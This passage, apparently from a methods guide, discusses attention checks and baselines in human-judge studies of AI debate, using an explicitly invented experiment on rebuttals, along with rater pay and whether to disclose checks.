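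Workers had to rate the damaged chatbot clearly lower than the real ones to pass Ji and colleagues' filter, so the remaining workers' ratings of it can't show how carefully they judged the real chatbots.

The simplest remedy is to use some checks to remove raters and others to measure those who remain. With only four questions, researchers can take each question in turn and count the mistakes on it among raters who passed the other three. In the example, this gives an estimate of about 14%, which is a little too high because these raters have passed three checks instead of four, but far better than 1.2%.

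### An invented model report

In an invented experiment, researchers test whether rebuttals help people judge AI debates. Judges choose between two answers to a question about an article they can't read. Half read one argument for each answer, and the other half also read a round of rebuttals.

The researchers recruit 230 people and exclude 30 who make at least two mistakes on four qualifying questions, a rule they set in advance. Each judge sees twelve ordinary questions and one with the weak baseline, in which the case for the wrong answer comes from a debate about a different article. The researchers don't exclude judges for choosing that answer. They predict that judges will choose it less than 10% of the time, and commit to drawing no conclusion about rebuttals if judges choose it more than 30% of the time.

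| Judges' accuracy (invented) | With rebuttals | Without rebuttals |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the arguments | 612 of 1,200 (51%) | 624 of 1,200 (52%) |
| After reading the arguments | 696 of 1,200 (58%) | 672 of 1,200 (56%) |
| Questions the model gets right by itself | 549 of 900 (61%) | 522 of 900 (58%) |
| Questions the model gets wrong by itself | 147 of 300 (49%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Students | 354 of 600 (59%) | 336 of 600 (56%) |
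| Crowd workers | 342 of 600 (57%) | 336 of 600 (56%) |
| All judges, including those excluded | 786 of 1,380 (57%) | 762 of 1,380 (55%) |

The rows after the second also refer to accuracy after reading. Rebuttals raise accuracy by 2 points, with a 95% interval of −3 to +7 that accounts for each judge giving twelve verdicts. The model is right 75% of the time when asked directly, so the judges would have done much better by accepting its answer.

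The main result is therefore a small difference that could easily be chance. Rebuttals might not help, or too few judges might have been reading them. Guessing shrinks real differences, so dividing 7 points by the share of considered verdicts gives the largest benefit the rebuttals could plausibly have had for judges who were paying attention.

| Baseline's wins (invented) | 95% interval | Highest plausible share of guesses | Largest plausible benefit of rebuttals |
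|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 200 (5%) | 3% to 9% | 18% | 9 points |
| 50 of 200 (25%) | 20% to 31% | 63% | 19 points |
| 90 of 200 (45%) | 38% to 52% | 78% | 32 points |

(In the last row, doubling the top of the interval would set no limit at all. The 78% comes from the ordinary questions. Judges with rebuttals were wrong on 39% of those that the model got right, and no more than twice that share can have been guesses.)

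If the baseline wins 5% of the time, the prediction was correct and most judges were evidently reading. If judges also guessed about as often on the ordinary questions as on the baseline, the researchers can conclude that rebuttals improved accuracy by no more than about 9 points on questions like these.

If the irrelevant argument wins 25% of the time, the same 2-point difference is inconclusive. Perhaps half the verdicts were guesses, in which case rebuttals could be quite useful to an attentive judge. Or perhaps the judges read everything and a quarter of them found an irrelevant argument convincing. The report should give both explanations and say that the experiment can't rule out a benefit of almost 20 points from rebuttals.

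If the baseline wins 45%, the judges could barely tell a relevant argument from an irrelevant one, and the interval includes the 50% expected from guessing. By their own rule, the researchers can't conclude anything about rebuttals. They need to find out what went wrong with the judges or the instructions before rerunning the experiment. Without the baseline, all three reports would have contained the same table of results and probably the same conclusion, that rebuttals don't help.

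### Cost and pay

Suppose each debate takes five minutes and judges earn £12 an hour, so a verdict costs £1. The 200 remaining judges' ordinary verdicts cost £2,400, and their baseline verdicts cost another £200. Asking all 230 people four one-minute qualifying questions costs £184. The 30 excluded judges each read thirteen debates, which costs £390.

The checks therefore add £774, or about a third, to the cost of the ordinary verdicts, and about half of that, £390, goes to people whose verdicts don't count in the main result. The researchers could save the £390 by sending those people home after the qualifying questions, but then they couldn't report results before exclusion. As a compromise, they could let ten of the 30, chosen at random, continue and give their verdicts extra weight when calculating the results before exclusion.

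Researchers should normally pay excluded raters, as Graham and colleagues did, because many people fail a check in good faith. Refusing to pay also gives people a reason to ask a chatbot for the answers to the checks. Researchers can withhold pay for clear cheating, which they should define before the work starts. Only 29% of the papers Mei and colleagues reviewed gave any information about pay. Belz and Thomson ask whether participants received payment, but a researcher could truthfully answer yes after paying only those who passed the checks.

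### Should raters know about the checks?

Researchers can tell raters that some questions are checks without saying which ones. This is more honest than hiding the checks entirely, and it discourages raters from clicking through. It may also make raters more careful than they would be in an ordinary job, so the results could overstate how well people oversee AI when nobody is testing them. If every group gets the same notice, comparisons between the groups are still fair.

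Recchia and colleagues truthfully warned judges that the model was not always correct. A stronger, more specific warning can change the task. Judges who hear that some of the AI's arguments are deliberately wrong will probably become more suspicious, so they will catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. In signal detection terms, their response bias would shift even if their sensitivity stayed the same.

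The report should quote the exact wording of the notice given to judges, since "some questions check your attention" and "some answers are false" could produce different results. If the budget allows, researchers can give the notice to a random half of the judges and measure its effect. Either way, they should tell every judge afterwards which arguments were false, especially when the subject is medicine or law and a judge might act on what the AI said.
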